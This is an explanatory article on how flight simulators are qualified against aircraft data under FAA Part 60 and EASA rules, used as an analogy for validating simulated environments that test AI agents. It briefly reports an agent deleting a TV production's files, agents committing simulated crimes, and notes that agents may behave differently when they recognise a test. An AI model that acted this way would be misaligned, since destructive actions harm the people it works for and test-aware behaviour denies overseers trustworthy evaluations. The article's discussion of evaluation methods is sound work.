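# Flight simulator qualification and the testing of AI agents in simulated worlds

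## Flight simulators, AI agents and the gap between simulation and reality

A flight simulator reproduces an aircraft's cockpit and how the aircraft responds to its controls, so that pilots can practise and take examinations on the ground. Regulators use the broader term flight simulation training devices (FSTDs), which covers everything from a fixed cockpit trainer to a full replica on a motion platform. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades these devices. Its *National Simulator Program (NSP)* page lists flight training devices at levels 4 to 7 and full flight simulators at levels A to D, with D the highest.

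In a flight simulator, an instructor can fail an engine seconds after take-off, watch the crew make mistakes, and start again. EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, a page from the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives the purpose as keeping pilots competent in a "safe, controlled and cost-effective environment". AI developers now want something similar, because a system that can spend money, edit files or write to customers can do damage on its first day, and they would like to see its mistakes somewhere harmless first. That only helps if behaviour in the artificial setting predicts behaviour in the real one. Aviation regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and they compare the simulator with the aircraft, measurement by measurement, before anybody's performance in it counts.

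### The device, the pilot and the aircraft

When an airline pilot passes a simulator test, the result involves three separate official findings that are easy to confuse.

Qualification is a regulator's finding that a particular simulator represents a particular aircraft well enough for listed tasks. The current US rule is *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Under this rule, nobody may count time in a device towards a pilot's required training or examination unless the FAA has qualified the device. The rule normally requires the manufacturer's flight-test data from the real aircraft, and a document called the qualification test guide compares the simulator's results with those data. If the device passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification that lists the aircraft's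 make, model and series, its configuration down to details such as the engine model, the level of the device, and any tasks left out. If the operator moves the simulator to a different location, "regardless of distance", the qualification lapses until the device passes another evaluation or the FAA decides that it needs none.

The examination assesses the pilot. Under eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, the pilot in command of certain aircraft must hold a type rating, an authorisation for that particular type. eCFR's *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* allows an applicant for a jet rating to take nearly all of the test in a simulator of Level C or higher if they already have enough experience in real aircraft, for instance 500 hours in the same type, or 2,000 hours in all with at least 500 in turbine-powered aeroplanes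 of the same class. An applicant who meets none of the listed conditions must either do part of the test in an actual aircraft, including a take-off, an instrument approach and a landing, or accept a restricted certificate, which bars them from commanding that type until they have flown it for 25 hours supervised by a fully rated captain. The FAA therefore relies on a simulator-only test mainly for pilots who already have experience in real aircraft.

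The FAA uses a different process for aircraft, certifying a design after inspections, ground tests and flight tests of the actual aircraft. For most new designs, Part 21 of the regulations in the eCFR requires at least 150 hours of operation to show that the aircraft is reliable, or at least 300 hours if it has turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft. From here on, "certification" means a formal finding that a pilot, an aircraft or an AI system itself meets a standard for real use, and "qualification" refers to simulators.

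Each finding depends on the one before it. Flight tests of the aircraft produce recordings, evaluators use the recordings to check the simulator, and examiners use the simulator to check the pilot. A pilot's failure in an excellent simulator doesn't mean the simulator is at fault. But if the simulator was checked against bad recordings, a pilot can fly it well and pass without showing that they can fly the real aircraft.

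### The same parts in a test of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes such agents as systems that reason through a problem, plan, use tools and carry out the task. For example, a shop might use an agent to handle returns. When a customer writes that her new kettle leaks, the agent looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, asks for a photograph and sends the refund through the payment system.

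Before the shop lets the agent deal with real customers, it builds a practice returns desk with invented orders and a payment system that moves no money. The practice desk corresponds to the flight simulator, the agent to the pilot, and the real desk to the aircraft. The shop has to find out both whether the agent does well at the practice desk and whether the practice desk is like the real one. Until it knows how alike the two desks are, a high score is weak evidence that the agent will handle real returns well.

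Validation means comparing a simulation's output with observations of what it simulates. The shop might count how often customers at the practice desk quote the wrong order number or lose their temper, and compare those counts with its records of real customers from last March. Those records are its reference data, the real-world measurements used to validate the simulation. For aircraft, the reference data are mainly flight-test recordings.

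The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. If the agent wrongly refunds 2 customers in 100 at the practice desk and 5 in 100 at the real one, the gap on that measure is 3 in 100. The shop cannot know this figure until the agent has worked at the real desk for a while. Validation is an attempt to establish beforehand how large the gap could be.

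OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing that model's reply and having the new model write one instead. OpenAI names two main sources of error in the resulting forecasts. The simulated setting may be unfaithful, particularly where a tool has to read from or write to something that keeps changing, such as the web or a user's files, or people may make different requests once the new model is out. At the returns desk, the practice payment system may never time out, although the live one does, and better engineering would fix that. But customers may also discover that the agent is generous and start to send in doubtful claims, which no amount of work on the payment system would reveal in advance. A flight simulator's model of the aircraft doesn't have this second problem, because an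 aircraft's aerodynamics don't change when a new pilot takes over.

The analogy is also weak because workplaces change more freely than aircraft designs. The FAA can tie a simulator to one make, model and series because a certified design stays the same between controlled changes. A returns desk has no certified design, and a shop may change its policies and software in the same week. Reference data for an agent's workplace therefore become outdated in a way that flight-test recordings mostly do not.

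Companies that sell AI agents already compare testing them to training pilots in simulators. Salesforce's *AI research advances enterprise agentic readiness* introduces CRMArena-Pro, the firm's test environment for business agents, by noting that pilots train in simulators and do not learn to fly in a storm. This is a reasonable argument for rehearsal, but an airline simulator gets its official standing from comparison with flight-test data. A pilot would get no credit for hours in a device that had not been compared with such data.

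### Why developers want evidence before release

Agents act with real tools, and some of their actions are hard to undo. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, somebody had given the agent access to the production server, and months of work were lost. A person can decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with permission to delete files can do so before anyone intervenes. UK AISI identifies this reduced oversight of real-world actions as a source of new risks and calls the testing of agents "nascent". Developers can't always test agents safely through a cautious public trial. For example, nobody should give an agent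 real patients' medical records to find out whether it leaks them. Even a private test can do harm if the agent uses live tools. A single agent task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and OpenAI considered it potentially dangerous to replay such tasks with real access, so it had another language model imitate the tools' responses.

*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict performance in the real world. A more lifelike simulation might predict it better, or might only look more realistic, which is why the comparison with reference data matters so much.

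### When the other agents are part of the environment

The shop can validate its practice desk once and then use it to test one agent after another. This isn't possible in a simulated society, an artificial environment in which many AI agents interact over time with shared resources, rules and records. Each agent there deals mostly with other agents. To that agent, the others are part of the simulator, like the weather and the runway in a flight simulator, but they are also being tested.

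An agent's test results can change with the other agents in its simulated world. In Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, agents running on Anthropic's model Claude committed no crimes in a simulated town where every agent ran on Claude, but committed some in a town they shared with agents running on other companies' models. The roles and rules were the same in both towns, and the Claude agents ran on the same model.

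Under the aviation rule in the eCFR, an operator who changes a simulator's software in a way meant to affect how it flies must notify the FAA before anyone uses the device for credit again, and the FAA may require a new evaluation. In a simulated society, upgrading one agent's model is this kind of change for every other agent. Developers release new models every few months. A validation done with the earlier models doesn't cover the new population unless someone has shown that the swap makes little difference.

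A tester can avoid part of the difficulty by keeping the background agents fixed and evaluating one candidate at a time. The background agents then count as part of the simulator, so they need their own reference data on the behaviour of the agents the candidate will meet in real use. The test can then support a claim about the candidate among those particular agents. It doesn't show what happens when a thousand copies of the candidate meet one another, which may be the more likely situation for an agent that sells well.

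### Two kinds of simulation with one name

The agents discussed so far are real, and only their surroundings are simulated. The agent at the practice returns desk is the same one that will work at the real desk. Researchers also use "simulation" to mean something different, in which language models stand in for human beings. To predict how a town would respond to a new epidemic rule, for example, a researcher might write a few hundred short biographies, have a language model play each person, let them talk, and treat the outcome as a forecast about people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) attributes part of the appeal to experiments that would be too costly or infeasible with human participants. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes populations of such models as fast becoming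 instruments of social science. It separately mentions a proposed "AI agent behavioural science" that would study what agents do for its own sake.

This distinction determines which reference data to use. Real agents in an artificial world should be compared with records of agents at work, and stand-ins for people with records of people. The same run can therefore be good evidence for one purpose and poor evidence for the other. If a hundred agents in a simulated market begin to hoard grain, researchers learn something about those agents in that market, whatever human traders would have done. A claim about human traders requires data on human traders, and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers often accept a plausible-sounding transcript instead.

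That paper also shows how easily the two kinds are confused. It lists Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, among its examples of agent societies used as social simulators. Moltbook's members have reportedly produced token economies and even a religion, but they need not represent anyone else. Their posts are real behaviour, and become a simulation of human society only when someone uses them to draw conclusions about humans.

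A simulation may match people's behaviour at one level but not at another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) argues that models can reproduce a group's overall course without reproducing how its individual members behave. Such a match may be enough to forecast the group's overall behaviour under familiar conditions, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the group would do if the rules changed.

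Many tests of agents combine real and simulated parts. The practice returns desk needs customers, and the cheapest way to get them is a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a human customer. Even though the agent is real, the shop will overestimate its performance if the simulated customers are more patient than real ones.

### What a simulation can support

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research on groups of interacting agents, asks for test environments that come with a principled account of when conclusions drawn from them can be trusted. The general question is which claims about real behaviour a simulation can support, and what evidence must back the simulation.

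The answer depends heavily on the claim. A few good runs at a reasonable practice desk are nearly enough to show that the returns agent can issue a refund. To show that it will wrongly refund fewer than 1 customer in 100 next month, the shop needs practice customers who resemble the real ones in their mix of complaints and tricks, and preferably a record of accurate earlier forecasts. To show that ten thousand such agents, dealing with one another for rival shops, will not drift into fixing prices, the shop needs observations of real groups of agents in a market that may not exist yet.

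## How a flight simulator is tested against the aircraft

American airlines already did most of their training in simulators when the FAA wrote its present rule for qualifying simulators. According to the FAA (2006), airlines had been able since 1980 to do all of a pilot's required training and testing in a simulator if it was good enough. But many of the technical criteria were in advisory circulars, which only offer guidance. Operators outside the airline rules needed individual exemptions, each with slightly different conditions, and the FAA found the growing number of exemptions hard to manage. Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the new rule, made the criteria binding.

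The eCFR text in force in July 2026 sets out the procedure for aeroplane full flight simulators. It makes one organisation, the sponsor, responsible for each simulator. The sponsor is an airline, a flying school or a training centre, and stays responsible even if it pays somebody else to prepare the documents and maintain the simulator.

### Recording the aircraft

Qualification starts with flights in the real aircraft. The people collecting the data follow a flight-test plan that specifies, for each manoeuvre, the pilot's control movements, the weather, the starting conditions, the aircraft's configuration and the data to record. The plan must also include anything else an engineer would need to recreate the flight conditions in the simulator. The configuration includes weight and centre of gravity, because a heavy aircraft responds differently from a light one. If an engineer sets the simulator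 to the wrong weight, a perfect mathematical model can fail the comparison with the flight data, or a poor one can pass.

Most of these recordings come from the aircraft's manufacturer, which flies many of the same manoeuvres anyway to get the design certified. The supplier must present the data "without alteration, adjustments, or bias". It may correct a known calibration error, such as an airspeed sensor that always reads 2 knots high, if the test guide explains the correction. Smoothing out a bump in the data because the simulator fails to reproduce it would break the rule.

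The FAA notes in the regulation that inexperienced suppliers often send it reference data that are irrelevant, wrongly marked or poorly justified, sometimes with too little information about how the manoeuvre began. It has had to refuse such data, and it advises new suppliers to discuss their plans with it well before any test flights.

Flight tests are expensive, and for some conditions no recordings exist. The FAA may then accept results from the manufacturer's engineering simulation, if the manufacturer has validated the underlying models against flight tests. The tolerance generally shrinks to 40% of the usual one, so an allowance of 3 knots becomes 1.2 knots. The FAA's reason is that the training simulator runs the same models that produced the reference results, so the two should agree almost exactly. This agreement is weaker evidence about the aircraft than a match with flight recordings,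 because an error in the shared models would affect both results and the comparison would not reveal it.

Crews for a new aircraft type need training months before the first aircraft enters service, when the final data are not yet available. The FAA can therefore grant an interim qualification based on predicted data that a limited set of flight tests has confirmed. The manufacturer should explain its prediction method and show how well it worked on similar projects, for instance by using it to predict an older model's data and comparing the result with that model's final data. Interim qualification normally expires after two years, and the sponsor has to apply again with the final data.

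### The test guide

The sponsor then assembles the qualification test guide. It has an entry for each numerical test, with the test's purpose, starting conditions, instructions and tolerances, a copy of the aircraft data with the source document and page number, and the simulator's dated result. When the sponsor plots the simulator's curve over the aircraft's, the aircraft's curve must remain visible. An inspector who has never seen the device should be able to pick an entry, repeat the test and check the result.

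Every entry must also list the variables that the test procedure drives or constrains, so that an inspector knows which matches are not evidence of the simulator's accuracy. In a typical automatic test, a program feeds the simulator the control movements that the test pilot made in the aircraft, and the simulator calculates the aircraft's response. The control movements match the recording because they were copied from it. If the program also forced the airspeed to follow the recording, the airspeed would match for the same reason.

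Simulators at the two highest levels, C and D, must be able to run the tests automatically, but it must also be possible to run every test by hand. The sponsor may do the testing at the factory, but must then repeat at least a third of the tests where crews will train.

A builder who knows the test conditions could tune the model to be right only in those conditions. Part 60 also prohibits this, but the listed tests are poorly suited to detecting it because they don't examine any other conditions. A pilot who flies the simulator freely between the test points is more likely to detect it.

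### Comparing two recordings

The FAA calls the numerical comparisons objective tests. Most of them use a time history, a continuous record of how several variables change during a manoeuvre. The evaluator compares the aircraft's record with the simulator's throughout the manoeuvre. For a few steady conditions, the FAA accepts a snapshot of a single instant instead. The aircraft must have been in a steady state from 4 seconds before that instant until 1 second after it. This prevents anyone from choosing an instant when two otherwise different records happen to match.

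The tolerances in the following examples come from the FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), a consolidated edition of the rule. One of the simpler tests is the power change. With the aircraft on approach, the pilot increases thrust to the setting for abandoning a landing and leaves the other controls alone. Instruments record the response from at least 5 seconds before the change until 15 seconds after it is complete. The simulator must stay within 3 knots of the aircraft's airspeed, 100 feet of its altitude, and 1.5 degrees or 20% of its pitch angle, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. Where a test gives two tolerances for one variable, the sponsor may normally use the looser one, so the pitch limit is 1.5 degrees when the aircraft's nose is at 5 degrees and 2 degrees when it is at 10.

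The table gives invented readings for such a test.

| Seconds after thrust increase | Aircraft | Simulator | Difference | Pitch limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 kt, 3,000 ft, 3.0° | 140 kt, 3,000 ft, 3.0° | none | 1.5° |
| 5 | 141 kt, 3,010 ft, 6.0° | 142 kt, 3,015 ft, 7.2° | 1 kt, 5 ft, 1.2° | 1.5° |
| 10 | 139 kt, 3,110 ft, 10.0° | 141 kt, 3,140 ft, 11.8° | 2 kt, 30 ft, 1.8° | 2.0° |
| 15 | 135 kt, 3,270 ft, 12.0° | 140 kt, 3,340 ft, 13.5° | 5 kt, 70 ft, 1.5° | 2.4° |

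At 15 seconds the simulator is 5 knots too fast and fails, although its altitude and pitch are still acceptable. Its engines are probably producing too much thrust, because it has ended up both higher and faster than the aircraft. An engineer who saw only the airspeed could not distinguish excess thrust from a fault in the simulated drag or in the way the nose moves. Part 60 forbids evaluators to rely on a single variable when they have to use judgement in reading the flight-test data.

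The regulation says tolerances exist because mathematical models and reference data are often inexact. It does not present them as measurements of how large an error would mislead a pilot. A result within tolerance therefore means the simulator matches the recording about as closely as the FAA thinks it reasonable to demand. A test fails when the result "clearly" falls outside the tolerance.

The landing test shows how much can depend on the choice of limits. It runs from at least 200 feet above the ground until the nosewheel touches the runway. The simulator must stay within 3 knots of the aircraft's airspeed and within 1.5 degrees each of its pitch angle and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Its height must be within 10 feet or 10% of the aircraft's, whichever is greater. This allows an error of 20 feet at 200 feet, and 10 feet anywhere below 100 feet. The height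 limit alone would therefore let the simulator be on the runway while the aircraft was still 10 feet above it.

Other tests partly make up for this. In the automatic landing test, the simulator's rate of descent at touchdown must be within 140 feet per minute of the aircraft's. The test for ground effect, the change in aerodynamic forces close to the runway, allows a height error of 5 feet or 10%. A simulator that passed the normal landing test with a badly timed touchdown would have trouble passing these, so the evidence about landings comes from the whole group of tests.

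### A worked example: the phugoid

If a pilot disturbs an aircraft in level cruise and then leaves the controls alone, the aircraft may begin a slow series of climbs and descents. It speeds up as it descends, and the extra speed produces more lift, so the aircraft climbs again until it has lost that speed. Engineers call this motion the phugoid.

The test lasts for three full cycles, or fewer if that is enough to show how quickly the swings shrink or grow. On aircraft with computerised flight controls, the crew flies the test in a degraded control mode so that the computers don't hide the aircraft's natural motion. The simulator's period, the time one full cycle takes, must be within 10% of the aircraft's. If the aircraft's period is 60 seconds, the simulator passes with any period from 54 to 66 seconds.

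Comparing the timing of the oscillation, as the FAA does, is more sensible than checking the altitude at every moment, because a small error in timing adds up to a large error in altitude over a long oscillation. After 180 seconds, an aircraft with a period of 60 seconds has completed three cycles and is back at the top of its climb. A simulator with a period of 54 seconds has completed three and a third, and is already descending below its average height. If each swings 400 feet above and below that average, their altitudes now differ by about 600 feet, six times the altitude tolerance in the power-change test. The simulator is still a fair copy of an aircraft that slowly rises and falls about once a minute.

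It also compares how quickly the swings change in size. Here the simulator must come within 10% of the time that the aircraft's swings take to halve or double, or within 0.02 of its damping ratio. The damping ratio is a number that describes how fast an oscillation dies away. At zero the swings continue for ever at the same size, a small positive value makes them shrink slowly, and a negative value makes them grow. For a lightly damped oscillation, the two measures are connected by

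time to half amplitude ≈ 0.11 × period ÷ damping ratio.

The aircraft's swings halve in about 132 seconds if their period is 60 seconds and their damping ratio is 0.05. A tolerance of 10% on that time allows the simulator 119 to 146 seconds. The sponsor may instead use the looser alternative tolerance, which allows damping ratios from 0.03 to 0.07, or 95 to 221 seconds at the same period.

This means that if an aircraft's damping ratio is 0.01, the simulator's may be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.03, so the simulator's swings may grow where the aircraft's shrink. The error is less serious than it looks, because the swings take about 11 minutes to halve at 0.01 or to double at −0.01, and a pilot will have corrected the motion long before then. Where the direction of a change matters more, the FAA can explicitly require the simulator to match it. For example, the spiral stability test examines whether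 an aircraft left in a gentle bank rolls level or keeps steepening. The simulator must show the "correct trend" as well as meet the numerical limit.

The tolerance for damping is wide in percentage terms but harmless in the cockpit. Recognizing this required understanding both the physics and the pilot's job. A uniform rule of "within 10%" for every variable would have been stricter for damping without improving training.

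### What pilots are asked to judge

Pilots must also fly the simulator and compare it with the aircraft. The sponsor chooses pilots qualified in that aircraft, and they fly all the tasks listed for the level the sponsor wants. Based on their findings, the sponsor's representative signs a statement that the simulator performs and handles like the aircraft within the normal operating envelope, the range of conditions in which crews ordinarily fly. The pilots, or other trained people, also check that the cockpit and simulated systems match those of the aircraft. The FAA calls this part subjective testing.

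Some simulator features, such as the motion platform, have no adequate numerical test. When an aircraft accelerates down a runway, the crew feel a steady push in the back, but a platform fixed to a floor runs out of room almost at once. It moves forward briefly and then tilts nose-up, so that gravity presses the pilots into their seats. The real aircraft never makes this tilting movement. Part 60 requires engineers to measure the platform's response, but they have to compromise between reproducing the push and limiting the rotation. Under Part 60, someone should also tune the system subjectively from the pilot's seat. The regulation calls for recordings of the platform's motion in certain training manoeuvres but sets no tolerance for them.

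Pilots can also notice combinations of small errors. If a simulator's controls are slightly heavy and its response is slightly late, a pilot may keep overcorrecting while trying to hold a steady approach, even though both errors are within limits. An automatic test that replays recorded control movements cannot reveal this problem, because the recorded movements do not change in response to the simulator.

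Human judgement also has weaknesses. No pilot could tell a phugoid period of 60 seconds from one of 66. People also adapt to a simulator, and after an hour its quirks may feel normal. Judgement is least reliable in rare emergencies, which are a main reason for having simulators. Few airline pilots have lost an engine just after take-off in the real aircraft, so the flight-test recording is better evidence than their opinion that the simulator "feels right" in that situation. If the aircraft is new to the sponsor, the rule even accepts pilots who are qualified only in another aircraft of similar size and configuration.

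Both methods can fail where test crews have gathered little data and ordinary pilots have little experience. In a full stall, for example, the FAA's 2016 numerical limits apply only up to the angle of attack at which the wing stalls. Beyond that angle, the simulator only has to show the correct trend.

### The FAA's own evaluation

The sponsor sends the FAA its request and test guide, and the FAA normally sets a date for the evaluation within ten working days of finding the guide acceptable. An FAA team then runs objective and subjective tests on the simulator, and an FAA pilot assesses it. This check matters because nearly all the evidence so far comes from the sponsor, which chose the pilots, ran the tests and wrote the guide, and which wants the simulator in service.

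If a result looks wrong, the team may repeat the test or allow a correction to the guide. The FAA may also qualify the simulator at a lower level, so a device that fails the sound tests for Level D could still qualify at Level C. The evaluators do not have to try every task on the final list, so for some tasks the FAA relies on the sponsor's pilots.

If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification, which the sponsor must display in or beside the device. The statement leaves out tasks that nobody has tested or asked to have approved, which may include training for windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The sponsor adds the evaluation results to the test guide, which becomes the master guide for the life of the simulator. If the master guide is lost and the sponsor does not replace it within 30 days, the simulator automatically loses its qualification.

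A sponsor needs separate approval to use a qualified simulator in a particular training programme. Qualification also does not show that simulator training makes flying safer. When the FAA consulted the public on Part 60, one commenter said that the agency needed statistics proving that such training had reduced accidents. Responding to a group of comments that included this one, the FAA said that the rule set requirements for the devices and did not oblige anyone to use simulators instead of aircraft.

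### Keeping the qualification

A simulator wears out, and its owners repair and update it, so someone must check it within the 24 hours before use. The sponsor must also inspect it at least four times a year, at even intervals, and complete all the appropriate objective tests over the year. Instructors record every fault in a log, and no one may use the simulator to earn credit for a manoeuvre that depends on a broken part. The sponsor normally has 30 days to repair or replace the part.

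The FAA repeats its own evaluation every 12 months. It may do so more often if it learns of problems, or as rarely as every 36 months if the sponsor has a good enough quality management system. According to the guidance in the eCFR, an evaluation normally takes 4 hours of simulator time. The evaluators spend about a third of that time on 8 to 15 objective tests selected from the master guide and the rest flying a sample of tasks. The FAA may also arrive without notice. If a crew is training at the time, the evaluator can sit in the simulator and watch.

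These repeated tests are mostly meant to detect change. An operator can plot the new result over the simulator's original result in the master guide, which makes any drift easy to see without studying a noisy aircraft recording again. In the regulation's sample comparison of cockpit sound across 26 frequency bands, the original and later measurements differ by 1.1 decibels on average and 3.0 at most. For the flight tests, the guidance suggests no fixed tolerance between old and new results, and leaves the operator and the FAA to decide which discrepancies to investigate.

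A simulator can become out of date when new or revised data about the aircraft's behaviour become available. A sponsor that learns of such data has 10 days to tell the FAA, and 45 days to say when it will build them into the simulator or why it will not. If the sponsor alters the simulator in a way that affects how it flies, it must rerun all the applicable objective tests, have the appropriate people confirm again that the simulator represents the aircraft, and put the new results in the master guide. If it changes the software, it must record what it changed, when and why.

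The FAA generally judges a simulator for life by the standard in force at its first evaluation, and devices that qualified before 31 May 2016 do not have to meet the newer tests. This spares owners the cost of rebuilding equipment whenever the rules improve, but two simulators at the same lettered level may have met different requirements. For urgent safety reasons, the FAA can issue a directive that overrides the older standard and requires every affected sponsor to modify its device.

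Most of this depends on honest records. Part 60 used to contain its own section on false statements. The FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) replaced it, from 3 November 2025, with a general rule that covers most of aviation. The rule prohibits intentionally false statements, fraudulent alterations and the knowing omission of important facts, and the FAA can impose civil penalties on offenders. An honest mistake is not itself an offence, but the FAA may still suspend or withdraw an approval related to it. An earlier draft would have prohibited incorrect statements outright. The FAA changed it after airlines, pilots' associations and other groups objected that it would punish honest errors and discourage people from reporting safety problems.

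### Why the method works for aircraft

The procedure makes sense only if the aircraft stays much the same, crews and engineers can repeat its manoeuvres, instruments can measure what matters, and the aircraft behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Part 60 contains no argument for these assumptions, but its requirements depend on them.

Aircraft of one type are so alike that manufacturers can collect most of the flight data on the first version and use them to validate every simulator of that type. The FAA normally requires the test guide to include some new flight-test data for an engine if its thrust rating is at least 5% above the one already validated, or at least 15% below the lowest one validated. Engineers can set such a rule because they know which parts of the aircraft's behaviour depend on thrust.

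With the same weight, weather, starting conditions and control movements, an aircraft does nearly the same thing each time, and so does a simulator. Evaluators can therefore compare one flight with one simulator run. A simulator that updates its calculations 60 times a second may respond up to 16.67 milliseconds earlier or later from one run to the next, depending on when the control movement arrives, but the FAA does not treat that as a failure. If the same starting point could lead to very different outcomes, evaluators would need many runs of both the aircraft and the simulator to compare the two spreads of results.

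Measurement is easiest where the important physical variables are already known. Airspeed, height, pitch angle and control force have agreed units, and together they describe most of what an aircraft is doing in normal flight. Measurement works less well for qualities without such variables, such as the sensation of movement, and the FAA relies on pilots to judge those. For the shop's returns agent, wrong refunds are easy to count, but somebody has to decide what makes a refusal fair before anyone can measure fairness.

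An aircraft cannot recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, so Part 60 needs no safeguard against this. The people involved can cheat or deceive themselves, and several of the rules address that: suppliers must not adjust the data, builders must not tune the model to the test points, evaluators may arrive unannounced, and false records can lead to penalties. A test of an AI agent may also need a safeguard against the agent changing its behaviour, because it can sometimes recognise that it is being tested.

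## Fidelity levels and the training each one permits

Regulators grade simulators because some kinds of training need a closer copy of the aircraft than others. The American grades date from 1980, when the FAA began to let airlines move training out of the aircraft in three phases. Each phase required a better simulator than the last and allowed it to replace more flying. The FAA later renamed the phases Levels B, C and D, and used Level A for the simpler simulators that airlines already had.

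### Levels A to D

A full flight simulator at any of the four levels has a complete copy of one aircraft's cockpit, a view of the world outside and a moving platform. A platform can move along three axes and rotate around each, but at Level A, Part 60 requires only three of these six motions and a 45-degree-wide view for each pilot. Pilots can practise instrument approaches and many emergencies in a Level A simulator, but an airline cannot count landings made in it toward those its pilots are required to make.

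Level B adds a tested model of how the aircraft handles on the runway and just above it. Airlines may use a Level B simulator for the take-offs and landings that pilots must make regularly to stay current, and for the landings in their periodic checks. Level C requires motion in all six degrees of freedom and a view almost 180 degrees wide. In a Level C simulator, a pilot moving from one jet to another can do all the flight training, and an experienced first officer can train to become a captain.

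At Level D, the simulator's cockpit sound and vibration are also compared with recordings from the aircraft. An airline may use a Level D simulator for all the flight training and checking its pilots need, even if they have little experience of similar aircraft. Afterwards, pilots must still fly ordinary airline flights under supervision, and captains must pass a check during an ordinary flight.

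The simulator in the FAA's example is qualified at Level C only because it failed the sound tests for Level D. An airline that sees only the letter cannot distinguish it from a simulator whose builder never attempted Level D.

### Flight training devices

The FAA's flight training devices, levels 4 to 7, do not need a motion platform. A Level 4 device has the panels of a particular aircraft and at least one working system, but it doesn't have to simulate flight. A pilot could use one to learn the fuel system's switches. Level 5 adds flight, with aerodynamics typical of a class of aircraft. Level 6 has the aerodynamics of the specific aircraft and all its systems, so a crew can rehearse a complete procedure. Level 7 adds an outside view.

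European devices are harder to rank because which one is better can depend on the lesson. A level 2 flight training device (FTD 2) closely copies one aircraft's cockpit and systems but needs no outside view. A level II flight and navigation procedures trainer (FNPT II), which students use earlier in their careers, has an outside view but only a generic cockpit.

### Europe's capability signatures

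Europe is replacing the single level with a list of grades. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) entered into force on 30 April 2026, and nearly all of it applies from 30 April 2028. The accompanying technical standards, EASA's *CS-FSTD* (2026), came out on 15 July 2026 and apply from the same date in 2028.

Under the new system, a device receives a capability signature, which grades each of 14 features as none (N), generic (G), representative (R) or specific (S). For features that imitate the aircraft itself, the certificate also states what the device represents. A specific grade refers to an exact make, model and series, and a representative grade refers to a make and model. A generic grade refers only to a group of aircraft, described by characteristics such as the number and type of engines. A grade of none means that the feature is either missing or present but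 not required, in which case it must not distract the pilot.

The regulation includes a table for converting older devices, which shows how the old levels differ.

| Feature | FNPT II | FTD 2 | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck layout and structure | G | S | S | S | S | S |
| Flight control forces and hardware | G | R | R | R | S | S |
| Flight control systems operation | G | S | S | S | S | S |
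| Aircraft systems | G | S | S | S | S | S |
| Performance and handling on ground | G | N | G | R | S | S |
| Performance and handling in ground effect | G | G | G | R | S | S |
| Performance and handling out of ground effect | G | G | G | R | S | S |
| Sound | G | G | G | G | R | S |
| Vibration | N | N | G | R | R | S |
| Motion | N | N | G | R | S | S |
| Visual | G | N | G | G | R | S |
| Navigation | R | S | S | S | S | S |
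| Atmosphere and weather | G | N | G | G | S | S |
| Operating sites and terrain | G | N | G | G | S | S |

Nine features improve from Level B to Level C, including all three that describe how the aircraft performs and handles, while the step to Level D changes only sound, vibration and visuals.

The approach comes from Doc 9625, a manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. According to the European Commission, ICAO recommends qualifying devices by their features and fidelity levels. The FAA had already drawn on Doc 9625 when it revised its technical standards in 2016, so EASA's description of itself as the first agency in the world to implement elements of the manual is fair only for the signature.

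EASA's 2020 proposal had 12 features, which EASA reorganised after users objected to how it had separated the flight model from ground handling. Some users also wanted a grade for malfunctions. They had assumed that no device could earn the top grade, because many different causes can produce similar malfunctions. EASA refused, so a signature contains no separate grade for how faithfully a device reproduces a failure. In its responses to comments on the final guidance, EASA (2026) explains that operators should instead sample malfunctions during their routine tests and analyse the effects.

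### Choosing a device for steep turns

The signature allows an optional method of course design that EASA calls "task-to-tool". A training organisation starts with a task, looks up the minimum grade for each feature, and picks a device that meets every minimum, so a high grade for motion cannot make up for an outside view that falls below its minimum.

Each task has two sets of minimum grades, a lower one for introducing the task and earning some training credit, and a higher one for training the pilot to proficiency. EASA's *Update of the flight simulation training device requirements* (2024), a consultation draft, gives grades for each manoeuvre in an airliner course, including the steep turn, in which the pilot banks the aircraft at 45 degrees and turns through 180 to 360 degrees. The next table compares the draft's requirements with the grades of three existing kinds of device.

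| Feature | To introduce | To complete | FTD 2 | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight deck layout and structure | G | R | S | S | S |
| Flight control forces and hardware | R | S | R | R | S |
| Flight control systems operation | R | S | S | S | S |
| Aircraft systems | R | S | S | S | S |
| Performance and handling out of ground effect | R | S | G | R | S |
| Sound | N | G | G | G | R |
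| Vibration | N | R | N | R | R |
| Motion | N | R | N | R | S |
| Visual | G | R | N | G | R |
| Atmosphere and weather | G | G | N | G | S |

The other four features don't matter here, because the turn takes place well above the ground and needs no navigation aids. The FTD 2 is unsuitable even for a first lesson, because its handling is only generic and it has no graded outside view or weather. A Level B simulator is good enough for the first lesson but not for finishing the training, because its control forces, handling and visuals are each one grade too low. A Level C simulator meets every requirement.

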